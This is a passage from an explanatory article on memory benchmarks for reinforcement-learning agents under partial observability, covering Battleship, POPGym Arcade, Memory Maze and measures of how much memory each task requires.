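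However, the mask shows only where the agent has fired, not which shots hit. The network also does not receive the mask as an input. The mask only changes the probabilities the network has already computed. A recurrent agent must still remember two misses to conclude that a ship can't fit between them. If the network received the mask, it would need to remember only the hits, since every other masked cell would be a miss.

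All the learning agents in POBAX have the same mask, so it does not favor one over another. It does raise baseline performance by keeping even memoryless agents from repeating shots, so the difference between a recurrent and a memoryless agent mainly reflects the benefit of remembering results and reasoning about them.

In *POPGym*, Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) made the agent responsible for avoiding repeat shots. Hitting a ship earns a positive reward, a miss earns nothing and firing at the same cell again earns a negative reward. As in POBAX, the observation contains the position and result of the last shot. An agent therefore has to remember all its shots to avoid the penalty, yet agents with memory hardly outscored those without it. The fleet also differs from the one in POBAX. The POPGym documentation lists default ship lengths of 2, 3, 3 and 4, for a total of 12 cells. Because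 the rewards and fleets differ, scores from the two suites can't be compared.

### Is the "optimal" strategy optimal?

Tao and colleagues set the upper reference line in their Battleship results at the average score of what they call an optimal belief policy, which they credit to Berry. They calculated this score with a program. It is a more realistic target than 86 because Berry's strategy does not use the ships' locations, though this does not show that the strategy is optimal.

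*Constrained Optimal Querying* (2022) describes one-player Battleship as a problem of choosing questions. Each shot is a question about whether a particular cell contains a ship, and the optimal strategy is the one that needs the fewest questions on average over all possible layouts. DataGenetics provides simulations but does not prove or claim that its strategy is optimal.

Berry's strategy counts the possible placements of each remaining ship separately, adding one to a cell's count for every placement that would cover it. It then fires at the cell with the highest total across all ships. When a ship has been hit but not sunk, the strategy gives much more weight to placements that include the hit.

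These counts are not probabilities, so the strategy does not always pick the cell most likely to be a hit. Suppose the ships of lengths 5 and 2 are left, and the longer one fits in only one place, a strip one cell wide. Every cell in the strip is a certain hit. The three middle cells each have a count of 3, one for the long ship and two for the short one. Elsewhere, a cell with four untried neighbors has a count of 4 from the short ship alone, so the strategy picks that cell first. If the short ship has 20 possible places outside the strip, that shot hits only 20% of the time. The choice does no harm in this case, because the player has to find both ships anyway.

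The cell most likely to contain a ship is not always the best choice. Suppose only the ship of length 2 is left, and it lies in one of two separate 3 × 3 blocks of untried cells. The ship can fit in 12 positions in each block. The center cell is part of four of these positions and the middle cell of each side is part of three, so a shot at a center is more likely to hit (16.7% compared with 12.5%). Berry's strategy would try both centers first.

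Every possible ship placement in a block includes exactly one of the four side cells, though. A player who fires only at side cells will hit the ship within eight shots, and in 4.5 on average. The ship's other half is then in one of three neighboring cells, and finding it takes two more shots on average, for a total of 6.5. A player who begins with the two centers needs at least 6.67, because missing both still leaves eight cells to try. The difference is small, but Berry's strategy is not optimal in this position.

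*How to survive the Squid Games using probability theory* (2024) describes a similar choice among four ways to search for a ship. One is to fire at cells in order of probability. Another is to follow a fixed pattern of diagonals, which is certain to find a ship of length 5 within 12 shots on the paper's board.

Berry's strategy uses information about which ships it has sunk, and therefore which lengths remain, whereas the agents in POBAX see only hits and misses. Tao and colleagues do not say whether their program gives the strategy this information. If it does, the reference score could be too high for an agent without it. Programs based on Berry's description may also differ from one another. The newsletter Ballpark Figures calls the page "light on implementation details", and Berry does not specify the extra weight for ship positions that include a hit.

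The reference score is therefore best treated as the result of a strong strategy, which an agent could in principle beat. An agent may also remember every shot and still score lower.

### Partially observable Pac-Man

Silver and Veness introduced a second large task in the same paper, a version of Pac-Man in which the player can't see the maze. The agent moves through a 17 × 19 maze with randomly placed food and four ghosts. It loses 1 at each step and 100 if a ghost catches it, and it earns 10 for each piece of food. Each of the four power pills lets it eat ghosts for 15 steps, and it earns 25 for each ghost it eats. The discount factor is 0.95.

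In Pac-Man, the agent observes only ten bits at each step. Four show whether it can see a ghost in each direction, one whether a ghost is within two steps, four whether there is a wall on each side, and one whether there is food in any of the eight surrounding squares. The task has about 10⁵⁶ states but only 1,024 possible observations. The wall bits can distinguish at most 16 kinds of square, so the agent has to work out its position from its earlier moves and observations. It also has to remember where it has already eaten the food, which is of little use if it doesn't know where it is. The agent and the ghosts both move in Pac-Man, whereas in Battleship the ships stay where they are and the agent always knows which cell it is firing at.

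Allen and colleagues rebuilt the game for learning agents, making the maze slightly larger and adding an eleventh bit for an active power pill. Their agent always starts on the same square and observes its last action, which makes it easier to keep track of its position. They also raised the reward for eating a ghost to 200, so scores in the two versions are not comparable.

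## What changes when the observations are images?

When observations are images, an agent has to learn to interpret what it sees as well as remember it. In the POBAX version of Battleship, a learning agent receives 101 numbers at each step, each with a fixed meaning, such as whether the last shot hit. A color image of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, hardly any of which mean much alone. The agent usually passes the image through a convolutional network, which detects small patterns such as edges and combines them into a shorter list of features for the memory to use. The same rewards have to train both the network and the memory, and if the network fails to pick out an important object, the memory cannot store it.

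A single image also omits motion, showing where a ball is but not its speed or direction. Two frames are enough to work these out. If the ball was in column 10 and is now in column 13, it is moving right at three columns per step. Researchers therefore usually treat one frame of an Atari game as partially observable and four consecutive frames as fully observable, as Tao and colleagues note.

An agent can infer velocity from a few frames, but it may need a much longer memory when objects block one another or leave the view. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) describes a task called Searing Spotlights, in which the agent moves through a dark arena and loses health whenever a spotlight hits it. In the endless version, each new coin is visible for six frames, and the agent then has up to 160 steps to collect it. The agent has to remember where the coin was and keep track of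 its own position in the dark.

Image observations make a low score harder to interpret. An agent that walks past a coin may have forgotten it, or may never have learned to recognize coins.

### Paired games in POPGym Arcade

POPGym Arcade, which first appeared in 2025, provides a fully observable and a partially observable version of every game. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games with three difficulty levels each. The two versions of a game have the same rules, rewards, image size and five actions (four directions and a button). They differ only in what the program draws on the screen, so the same network can play both.

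Wang and colleagues trained seven kinds of memory network and one memoryless network, with five runs per setting and 10 or 20 million steps per run. They used PQN, a form of Q-learning that trains on many copies of the game at once. Every memory network had a connection that bypassed its memory, so the agent could rely on the current image alone when that was enough.

The table shows scores on the easy level of seven games, where 1 is the highest possible score. The LRU (linear recurrent unit), a recurrent network with a linear memory update, had the best overall score of the seven memory networks. The human scores are averages over five people.

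| Game | What the partial version hides | Memoryless, full | Memoryless, partial | LRU, full | LRU, partial | Human, full | Human, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Treasure and explosives after the first image | 0.88 | −0.20 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Breakout | The ball while it falls, and the tail that shows its velocity | 0.86 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.10 | −0.84 |
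| Skittles | Each falling block, half of the time | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| MineSweeper | All tiles except the one under the cursor | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| CartPole | Cart and pole after the first image, but not their velocities | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Autoencode | The sequence of cards to repeat backwards | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
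| Tetris | Blocks that have landed | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.58 | −0.96 |

Navigator resembles a T-Maze with a picture in place of the sign. In the partially observable version, the agent sees the whole board once and then has to reach the treasure without touching the explosives. People did equally well in this version and the fully observable one, whereas the LRU's score fell by about half under partial observability. The LRU can evidently play the game when the board is visible, so it must have difficulty either storing the first image or planning a route from what it stored.

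In Autoencode, the agents score no better with all the cards on the screen, so they must be failing at something other than memory. Without the full version for comparison, a score of 0.27 on the partial version would seem to show poor memory. The Tetris scores don't measure memory either, because the memory networks lose almost immediately in both versions.

A perfect player would score the same in both versions of most of these games. Skittles may be an exception. A block will almost certainly appear at least once during its 11-step fall, but it may appear too late for the agent to dodge, so part of the difference between the two scores could remain even with perfect memory.

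### Battleship with a cursor

In POBAX's Battleship, the agent can fire at any cell it hasn't tried, while in POPGym Arcade's it moves a cursor one tile at a time and can fire only at the tile under it. POPGym Arcade's rewards follow the same pattern as in the original POPGym, with a penalty for firing at the same tile again. Its full version shows all past hits and misses. The partial version shows the result only for the tile under the cursor, and every other tile looks untouched.

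Even a memoryless agent can avoid repeated shots, although Wang and colleagues write that an agent needs memory for this. The cursor reveals a tile's result before the agent fires, so the agent can limit its shots to tiles that look untouched. It could sweep the board along a fixed route, firing at each untouched tile and moving on from each marked one. The number of moves is limited, so memory matters mostly for deciding where to go next.

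| Player | Easy, full | Easy, partial | Medium, full | Medium, partial | Hard, full | Hard, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| LRU | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| MinGRU (a simplified GRU) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| GDN (Gated Delta Net, whose memory is a matrix) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
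| Transformer | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Human | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The memoryless agent loses most of its score when the markers disappear, while the LRU loses almost nothing on the easy level. On the medium and hard levels, the LRU scores higher on the partial version than on the full one. Extra information can't hurt a perfect player, so the lower score on the full version must come from how the agent learns. The LRU also beats the human average on every partial version, although the human scores vary widely.

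Wang and colleagues calculate two quantities from the paired scores. The observability gap is an agent's score on the full version minus its score on the partial one. The memory bias is the score of an agent with memory on the full version minus the memoryless agent's score on that version. It measures the effect of adding a memory network to a task that doesn't need one.

An agent's score on the partial version equals the memoryless agent's score on the full version, plus the memory bias, minus the observability gap, so different combinations can produce the same score. Averaged over all games and levels, GDN and MinGRU scored 0.469 and 0.471 on the partial versions. GDN's observability gap was smaller by 0.090, but its memory bias was worse by 0.091, meaning it lost less when information was removed but started from a lower score on the full versions.

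A small gap does not prove that a network has a good memory, though. On easy Battleship, GDN has a gap of 0.02, but it scores 0.28 less than the memoryless agent when everything is visible. The transformer's gap on the hard level is zero because it scores zero in both versions. Averaged over all games, the memory bias was negative for all seven memory networks.

### What agents do with old images

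Wang and colleagues also looked at which past images influence an agent's decisions. They calculated how much a small change to each pixel of an earlier image would alter the agent's current value estimates. They then added up the results for each image and divided by the total for the episode to get that image's share of the influence.

In the fully observable versions, the current image contains everything the agent needs, so earlier images should have no influence. Yet images from the first two-thirds of the episode had a considerable share of the influence in every game and with every memory network, even though the agents could bypass their memory. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. It also appeared when they used PPO and when they set the discount factor to 0, which leaves the agent with only the immediate reward to predict.

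These measurements show how sensitive an agent is to old images, but not how much that sensitivity harms its performance. The LRU scored 0.99 on the full version of CartPole despite the smearing. The harm is easier to see when something unusual happens. Wang and colleagues added noise to a single image in a game of CartPole, and this changed the LRU agent's preferred action 50 and even 100 steps later. The convolutional network might have caused part of this change, since it had never processed such an image. They therefore shuffled the first few images of an episode, which changed the order but left every image familiar. This also altered the agents' later value estimates, so the memory must cause at least part of the problem.

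Wang and colleagues suggest smearing as a possible explanation for why adding memory lowers scores on fully observable games. Whether or not this is right, a long memory is risky because an agent that can remember a useful image for 100 steps can also remember a misleading one.

### Robots seen through single frames

Two of the image-based tasks in POBAX come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used to test robot control. Ant is a four-legged robot with eight motors, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with six. At each step, the agent sets the torque of every motor, and it earns reward mainly for moving forward. Tao and colleagues give the agent one 32 × 32 color image per step, with no earlier frames. The image doesn't show how fast the joints are moving, and one body part can hide another. At this resolution, a leg that moves less than a pixel between frames hardly changes the image,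 so even an agent with a good memory can measure slow movements only roughly.

The upper reference score comes from an agent that receives the simulator's own description of the robot (27 numbers for Ant and 18 for HalfCheetah) instead of images. Its lead over the image-based agents therefore reflects direct access to both the velocities and the position of every joint. A recurrent agent with perfect memory could still fall short because it misjudges a joint angle from the images.

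Another experiment by Tao and colleagues suggests that perception accounts for much of this lead. They trained agents on a version of Ant without images, giving a recurrent agent only positions and a memoryless agent both positions and velocities. The recurrent agent did better, so missing velocities alone probably do not explain why the full-state agent is ahead in the image-based version. The comparison is only suggestive, because agents trained for 50 million steps without images and for 5 million with them.

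A better upper reference would be an agent that receives the velocities as well as the same images. The gap between its score and the recurrent agent's would mainly measure what the recurrent agent fails to infer from earlier frames.

The comparison at the lower end is fairer because the memoryless agent sees the same images as the agents with memory. All three kinds of memory agent in POBAX beat it. But they also receive their last action as an input, which the memoryless agent does not. That action consists of torques, which contain some information about how the robot is moving, so a small part of the improvement may not require memory of past images.

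### Crafter without its inventory

Crafter is a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent sees the area around it from above, and a strip at the bottom of the screen shows its inventory and health. Tao and colleagues built their version on Craftax, a faster and larger related game, and cropped out this strip, so the agent has to remember what it has collected and used. The remaining image measures 27 × 33 pixels.

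The agent can choose from 43 actions and earns between 1 and 8 points the first time it completes each of 65 achievements. It also loses 0.1 points for each point of damage and gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers. Forgetting an item does not always do much harm, because an action that requires a missing item does nothing. An unsure agent can try the action and see what happens, which uses one step.

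In their main text, Tao and colleagues describe the upper reference as a transformer that plays with the inventory visible. This allows a much cleaner comparison than in Ant. If a second transformer plays without the inventory, both have to interpret the same landscape and remember objects that have left the screen. The difference between their scores then measures how much the second one loses by having to remember its inventory and health.

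The difference between the upper reference and the memoryless agent is less informative because the ordinary game is already partially observable. The map extends beyond the screen, and the transformer can remember a water source it passed earlier, which the memoryless agent could not do even if it saw its inventory.

The upper reference's input is uncertain. The appendix describes it as an agent that receives 8,268 numbers describing the nearby blocks, items and creatures, and the inventory. If this is correct, the agent doesn't need to interpret images, and its lead is ambiguous in the same way as in Ant.

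### Mazes from the inside

Mazes combine several of these difficulties because most of the maze is out of view at any moment and many places look alike. POBAX includes maze layouts from DeepMind Lab, a 2016 collection of 3D tasks, but Tao and colleagues replaced the 3D scenery with a simple grid. The agent sees only the six cells in front of it, encoded as twelve binary numbers that mark walls and the goal. It can move forward, turn left or turn right.

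The walls stay the same in every episode, but the agent and the goal start in random places. The agent can learn the map during training, just as it can learn the rock positions in RockSample. It needs memory to work out where it is and which parts of the maze it has searched. The full-state agent sees the whole maze, centered on its own position.

The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. Reaching the goal after 100 steps is therefore worth 0.37, and reaching it after 500 steps is worth less than 0.01. Episodes can last 2,000 steps in the smallest maze and 6,000 in the largest, so an untrained agent gets very little signal to learn from. Tao and colleagues had to run 256 copies of the first maze and 512 of the second in parallel before agents learned well. They left the third maze out of the benchmark because it was too hard for all three of their memory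 agents. They attribute the difficulty to sparse rewards and hard exploration as well as to the demands on memory.

*JAXenstein* (Tao and Konidaris, 2026) brought back the first-person view in May. It draws its mazes with the method of the 1992 computer game *Wolfenstein 3D*. For each column of the image, the program follows a ray from the viewer to the nearest wall and uses the distance to draw that column. This is about six times as fast as two comparable programs, ViZDoom and MiniWorld, but it cannot draw stairs or differences in height.

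The agents in JAXenstein see 64 × 64 images. Tao and Konidaris trained three recurrent PPO agents, one without an exploration bonus and two with different bonuses. One bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar views, and the other for actions whose effects it failed to predict. All three did poorly in the smallest DeepMind Lab maze, even when the goal stayed in the same place in every episode.

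A fixed goal should make this maze easier than the one in POBAX, where the goal moves and recurrent PPO still learned to outperform a memoryless agent. The images could explain the difference in results, but so could the training settings, which were not the same.

Poor exploration is another possible explanation. JAXenstein has a small maze called "simple", with one start and one goal, which Tao and Konidaris intended as an easy sanity check. Recurrent PPO failed to learn it without an exploration bonus. As in a long T-Maze, an agent that never reaches the goal can't show what it remembers. A version of the maze with a visible map would help separate poor exploration from poor memory.

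### Memory Maze

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, designed Memory Maze to make exploration easier and leave memory as the main difficulty. The maze contains three to six colored objects, depending on its size. The border of the image shows the color of the object to find next. When the agent touches that object, it earns 1 point and the border changes to another randomly chosen color. The objects stay in place and the agent must return to them repeatedly, so it saves time by remembering where they are. The agent sometimes starts near the right object, which gives it an early reward to learn from.

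The program generates a new maze for every episode, so the agent can't learn the map during training, as it can in the DeepMind Lab mazes. It has to remember the walls, the objects and its own position. In the largest maze, at 15 × 15 cells, an episode lasts 4,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at four steps per second.

The human scores come from one person, who played ten recorded episodes at each maze size. The upper bound comes from an oracle that knows the map and always takes the shortest path. In the largest maze, the person found 67.7 objects on average and the oracle 87.7, or 59 and 46 steps per object. The person collected objects slowly at first and faster later, as expected if the score depends on remembering the maze.

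Pasukonis and colleagues also tested directly what a network's memory contained. They trained a recurrent world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will see next, and then trained a second network to reconstruct the maze from the first one's memory. In the smallest maze (9 × 9 cells), the second network got 94.0% of the cells right, compared with 84.1% when it had only the current image. In the largest maze, it got 80.5% right, compared with 78.7%, so the world model had stored hardly any of that maze's layout.

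In another test, they trained an agent to collect the objects and also predict their positions. This raised its score in the largest maze from 5.6 to 14.7. They take the improvement as evidence that memory was the bottleneck, but the extra training may also have taught the agent to judge from an image where an object is, so some of the improvement could come from better perception.

### Learning the maze during the episode

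In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte reported the best scores so far on Memory Maze. They started with R2I (Recall to Imagine), an agent that learns a world model and improves its policy by practicing in imagined episodes. Normally, training ends before the test begins, so the agent has to keep everything about the current maze in its network's internal state. With the new method, the agent keeps training during the test.

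At the start of each test episode, the agent copies its trained networks. After every step, it updates the copy using equal numbers of sequences from the current episode and from earlier training. The old sequences keep the copy from overfitting to the few observations made so far. The part of the network that processes images stays fixed. After the episode, the agent discards the copy and starts again from the original. The copy's weights serve as a second memory for information about a single maze.

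In the 15 × 15 maze, this raised R2I's average score from 42.0 to 54.1, after 400 million steps of ordinary training. The agent now needs about 74 steps per object, down from 95. The increase closes almost half of the gap to the human score of 67.7. In the three smaller mazes, R2I had passed the human player without the new method.

Two further results suggest that the improvement comes from memory. The advantage grew during the episode, and after 4,000 steps the agent was collecting 53.7% more reward per step than without the method. If it had just become a better player, it should have been ahead from the start. Burchi and colleagues also tried the same number of extra updates with old sequences alone, in a simpler version of the task. R2I scored 171.7, compared with 171.6 without any updates. When the updates included sequences from the current episode, it scored 244.3.

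That simpler version, Memory Maze 2D, helps show what images add. The agent sees the nine cells around it from above, and its input is 75 numbers. Burchi and colleagues trained R2I and two other world-model agents, DreamerV3 and TWISTER, on both versions for 100 million steps. The table shows each score in the 15 × 15 maze as a percentage of the oracle's score, because the oracle's score differs between the versions.

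| Player | Memory Maze 2D | Memory Maze (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 77% |
| DreamerV3 | 15% | 7% |
| DreamerV3, training during the test | 59% | 9% |
| TWISTER | 23% | 26% |
| TWISTER, training during the test | 77% | 36% |
| R2I | 55% | 23% |
| R2I, training during the test | 78% | 33% |

With training during the test, all three agents do far better in the 2D maze than in the one with images. Unlike in the 2D maze's view from above, a place in the first-person images looks different from every angle, so the agent has to recognize that two images show the same corner before it can put them on the same map. The person did relatively better with images. The two versions also differ in how the agent moves and in the size of the networks, so images may not account for the whole difference.

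### Which tasks still work as quick checks?

A task used as a quick check should need only a few million training steps and clearly separate an agent with a working memory from one without. The image-based tasks are all slower to train on than the T-Maze in POBAX, which takes one million steps.

| Task | Training steps | Use as a quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Ant and HalfCheetah from images | 5 million | Good for short-term memory, but the upper reference also measures perception |
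| First DeepMind Lab grid maze | 10 million | Good, but needs many parallel copies |
| POPGym Arcade | 10 or 20 million | Good for some games |
| Second DeepMind Lab grid maze | 100 million | Too slow |
| Memory Maze 2D | 100 million | Too slow |
| Memory Maze | 100 to 400 million | Too slow |
| Crafter without inventory | 500 million | Too slow |

Navigator is probably the best choice in POPGym Arcade. On the easy level, a memoryless agent scores −0.20, the LRU scores 0.44 and people score 0.94, so the task can be used to detect both a broken memory and an unusually good one. The hard level of CartPole works as a simple pass-or-fail test, because the LRU scores 0.95 on the partially observable version and the memoryless agent scores 0.31. The easy level separates the two agents less well, with scores of 0.99 and 0.86. Autoencode and Tetris are unsuitable until agents can play the fully observable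 versions.

Training time depends on more than the number of steps. A step in the largest Memory Maze takes 90 milliseconds to simulate, compared with 0.16 milliseconds in the 2D version, but Burchi and colleagues still needed three to eight days to train an agent on one 2D maze. Training R2I for 400 million steps on the version with images took 28 days on two GPUs. DreamerV3 took almost two weeks to train on even the smallest Memory Maze, where its score of 32.7 is close to the oracle's 34.8.

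## What kind of uncertainty, and how much memory, does each task involve?

The tasks hide different things from the agent, so they require different amounts of memory. A T-Maze agent needs one bit, while a Battleship agent may need more than a hundred. The last column of the table gives the smallest sufficient statistic, excluding what the agent can already see, such as the rover's position in RockSample. The entries in the last three rows are rough descriptions, not exact results.

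| Task | What the agent can't see | Does it change during the episode? | Noisy observations? | Can the agent act to learn more? | How long must information last? | Smallest sufficient statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze | Which side the goal is on | No | No | Only in the active version | From the sign to the junction | 1 bit |
| RockSample | Which rocks are good | Only when the rover samples one | Yes, especially from far away | Yes, by checking rocks | Until the rover samples the rock or gives up on it | One log-odds value per rock |
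| Battleship | Where the ships are | No | No | Yes, with every shot | Until the last hit | Untried, hit or miss for each cell (at most 158 bits) |
| Ant and HalfCheetah from images | Joint velocities and covered body parts | Yes, constantly | No, but the images are coarse | Hardly | A few frames | Roughly the last few frames |
| DeepMind Lab grid mazes | The agent's position and the goal | Only the agent's position | No | Yes, by exploring | Until the agent reaches the goal | A probability for each combination of position, direction and goal |
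| Crafter without inventory | Inventory, health and everything off screen | Yes | No | Yes | Up to the whole episode | Item counts, health and a map of what the agent has seen |

### From one bit to one number per rock

In the T-Maze, the agent has to go east and then turn toward the goal. The correct turn depends only on the sign at the start of the history, even if everything after the sign looks the same. The agent therefore has to distinguish exactly two cases, which takes one bit. To predict when the junction will appear, it would need another 3.3 bits to tell the ten identical corridor squares apart, but this would not change any of its actions.

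In RockSample, only the quality of the rocks is hidden. As in the Tiger problem, an agent that stores the logarithm of the odds only has to add or subtract an amount after each reading:

ln((1 + η) / (1 − η)), where η = 2^(−d/d₀)

Here d is the distance to the rock and d₀ is the half-efficiency distance. At d = d₀, a reading changes the log-odds by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. On the rock's own square the change is infinite, because the reading is always correct. The agent only needs to remember the sum of these changes for each rock, since the order of the readings doesn't matter.

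These totals are real numbers, so no fixed number of bits can store them exactly. If the agent rounded each total to one of 16 levels, it would need 4 bits per rock, or 44 bits for 11 rocks and 60 for 15. An agent that knew for certain which rocks were good would need only one bit per rock.

### How many bits Battleship needs

Each of the 100 cells in Battleship is untried, a hit or a miss, which allows 3¹⁰⁰ different boards. Since log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585, about 158 bits are enough to store any of them.

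Most of these boards are impossible, such as one with 50 hits. The ships' positions and the agent's past shots together determine every mark on the board, which gives a tighter limit. The four ships have at most 484 million layouts, or 28.9 bits, and a record of which cells the agent has tried takes 100 bits, so the agent needs at most about 129 bits. If it could see which cells it had tried, it would need at most 29 bits. The true minimum is probably lower still, because the agent could treat an untried cell that must be empty like a miss.

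The networks in POBAX have plenty of memory for this. Tao and colleagues use a hidden size of 32 for the T-Maze, 256 for RockSample with 11 rocks, and 512 for both RockSample with 15 rocks and Battleship. These sizes count numbers, not bits. If a recurrent agent fails on one of these tasks, it probably has not learned what to store or how to use it.

### Hidden velocities and hidden positions

When only velocity is hidden, the last two frames are enough to estimate it, and a few more help if the images are coarse. Older frames add little because the robot's velocity has changed since then.

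POBAX also has the reverse case, in which Walker and HalfCheetah tasks show only velocities. To recover a position, the agent must add up its movements since the start of the episode. The running total is a single number for each hidden position, but it depends on every earlier step.

Morad and colleagues write that the control tasks in POPGym, which also hide positions, require only short-term memory, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* that an agent in the pendulum task needs all its past velocity readings. The physics suggests that the memory needed depends on what is hidden. Gravity changes a pendulum's speed by an amount that depends on its angle, so a few recent velocities and motor commands usually reveal the angle. A cart on a level track moves in the same way wherever it is, so its recent velocities don't reveal its position,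 and the agent needs a running total of them from the start.

### The gap between a cue and its use

The number of bits does not show how long an agent must keep them. For this, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, define the correlation horizon:

ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

An informative event begins at time t_e and ends Δt steps later, and the agent needs the information at time t_r. In a POBAX T-Maze with a corridor of length 10, the agent sees the sign at time 0 and turns at time 11. The sign lasts one step, so Δt = 0. The smallest window that includes the sign therefore has size ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1 = 11 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 12.

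Cherepanov and colleagues say a task tests short-term memory if ξ is no greater than the number of steps the agent can process at once, and long-term memory if ξ is greater. By this definition, the same T-Maze tests long-term memory in a GRU, which processes one observation at a time, and short-term memory in the POBAX transformer, which can access more than 100 earlier steps.

One of their experiments shows why this matters. They trained a transformer agent with a 14-step window on MiniGrid-Memory, another task in which the agent has to remember a cue down a corridor. The agent failed when the horizon was 22. When the corridor length varied, so that horizons ranged from 7 to 22, an agent with the same window had a high success rate. Many of these episodes were short enough for the cue to stay in the window. If all horizons from 7 to 22 were equally likely, an agent that remembered nothing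 beyond 14 steps and guessed between two choices in the longer episodes would still succeed 75% of the time.

A single memory horizon describes the T-Maze well, but not Battleship, where a good move can depend on results as recent as the shot before last and as old as the first shot, almost 100 steps earlier. According to Cherepanov and colleagues, the largest Memory Maze from Pasukonis and colleagues has horizons from 45 to 4,000 steps.

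A task with a shorter horizon can require more memory. In the easy version of POPGym's Repeat Previous task, the agent sees one of four values at each step and must repeat the value from four steps ago. The horizon is only 5, but the agent has to store four 2-bit values, or 8 bits in total. The T-Maze has a horizon of 12 but requires the agent to store only one bit.

Wang, Li and colleagues account for both time and quantity. Their "memory demand structure" is the smallest set of past steps needed to predict the next observation and reward, and a companion measure gives the number of bits each step contributes. For the T-Maze they get one bit, the same as the derivation above. For Repeat Previous they count only the 2 bits needed for the current answer, not the other values the agent is holding for later.

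Their measure can also overstate how much an agent has to remember, because predicting a reward may take more memory than earning it. Wang, Li and colleagues include tasks in which each reward arrives k steps late, so the agent has to know what happened k steps ago to predict the next reward. But the best action still depends only on the current state, and agents with memory did no better than a memoryless one.

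### The eight categories in POBAX

Tao and colleagues classify tasks by the form of partial observability rather than by how much memory they require. They list eight common categories, note that the list is not exhaustive, and allow a task to belong to several.

| Category | What makes the task partially observable | Tasks in POBAX |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy state features | Random noise added to the observation | None |
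| Visual occlusion | Objects or distance block the view | Ant and HalfCheetah from images, Crafter |
| Object uncertainty and tracking | The state of objects is unknown | T-Maze, RockSample, Crafter |
| Spatial uncertainty | The agent must find its position and perhaps build a map | Battleship, grid mazes, Crafter |
| Moment features | Positions or velocities are missing | Velocity-only Walker and HalfCheetah, Ant and HalfCheetah from images |
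| Unknown opposition | Other agents' policies are unknown | None |
| Episode nonstationarity | Parts of the task change between episodes | Battleship, grid mazes |
| Needle in a haystack | The agent must memorize a random sequence | None |

Some of these labels fit loosely. The T-Maze is labeled as object tracking, but nothing in it moves and the agent has only one fact to remember. In Crafter, which has the same label, the agent has to update its item counts and keep track of creatures that leave the screen. An agent could therefore solve the T-Maze perfectly without being able to track anything.

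Tao and colleagues class Battleship under spatial uncertainty, which they define as needing to find one's own position and possibly map the surroundings. A Battleship player has to map the board but has no position on it, and "object uncertainty" would describe the hidden ships at least as well.

The label "episode nonstationarity" could apply to almost every task in the suite. Battleship has it because the ships' positions change between episodes, but the goal in the T-Maze and the quality of the rocks in RockSample change between episodes too. RockSample has a noisy sensor but isn't in the noise category, which covers random noise added to the features of the state.

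The categories are useful for checking that a suite contains varied tasks, but less so for predicting an agent's score on one task from its score on another in the same category.

### POPGym's tags and a classification from psychology

Morad and colleagues use five tags for POPGym's 15 tasks, and some tasks have more than one:

- Diagnostic tasks test a specific ability, such as how long an agent can remember or how well it compresses information.
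- Control tasks are classic control problems with part of the observation removed.
- Noisy tasks require the agent to estimate something from many observations.
- Game tasks are card and board games, including Battleship.
- Navigation tasks are mazes, meant mainly to test memory over very long sequences.

Some of POPGym's tags describe a task's purpose, while others describe its subject or the kind of evidence it provides. POPGym does not include the T-Maze or RockSample, but the T-Maze would clearly be tagged "diagnostic", and RockSample both "noisy" and "navigation". "Noisy" means something different in POPGym than in POBAX. Count Recall, in which the agent reports how often it has seen a given value, is tagged "noisy" even though every observation is exact.

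A tag also does not guarantee that a task needs much memory. Morad and colleagues note that an agent can explore a loop-free maze with no memory by following a wall, and any other maze by storing only two locations. Finding the shortest way back to a place, as in Memory Maze, takes more memory.

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2025), in *Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, draw on psychology to divide memory tasks into object memory, spatial memory, sequential memory and memory capacity. In one of their capacity tasks, a robot sees up to seven colored cubes, one after another, and then has to pick out the same colors in any order. A sequential memory task also requires the robot to reproduce the order. With seven different colors, this adds log₂ 7! ≈ 12.3 bits to what the robot has to remember.

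### What the classic tasks leave out

The Rune T-Maze tests memory for the order of events, but the classic T-Maze, RockSample and Battleship do not, because their minimal sufficient statistics don't include that order.

The hidden facts in these three tasks also never change on their own. They do in the Endless T-Maze and Color-Cubes, both from *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*.

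None of the tasks involves an unknown opponent either. In the two-player board game Battleship, a good player might learn where their opponent tends to put ships. Silver and Veness's version places the ships at random, so there are no habits to learn. Tao and colleagues leave unknown opponents to multi-agent benchmarks, because that field is large and the system grows exponentially with the number of agents.

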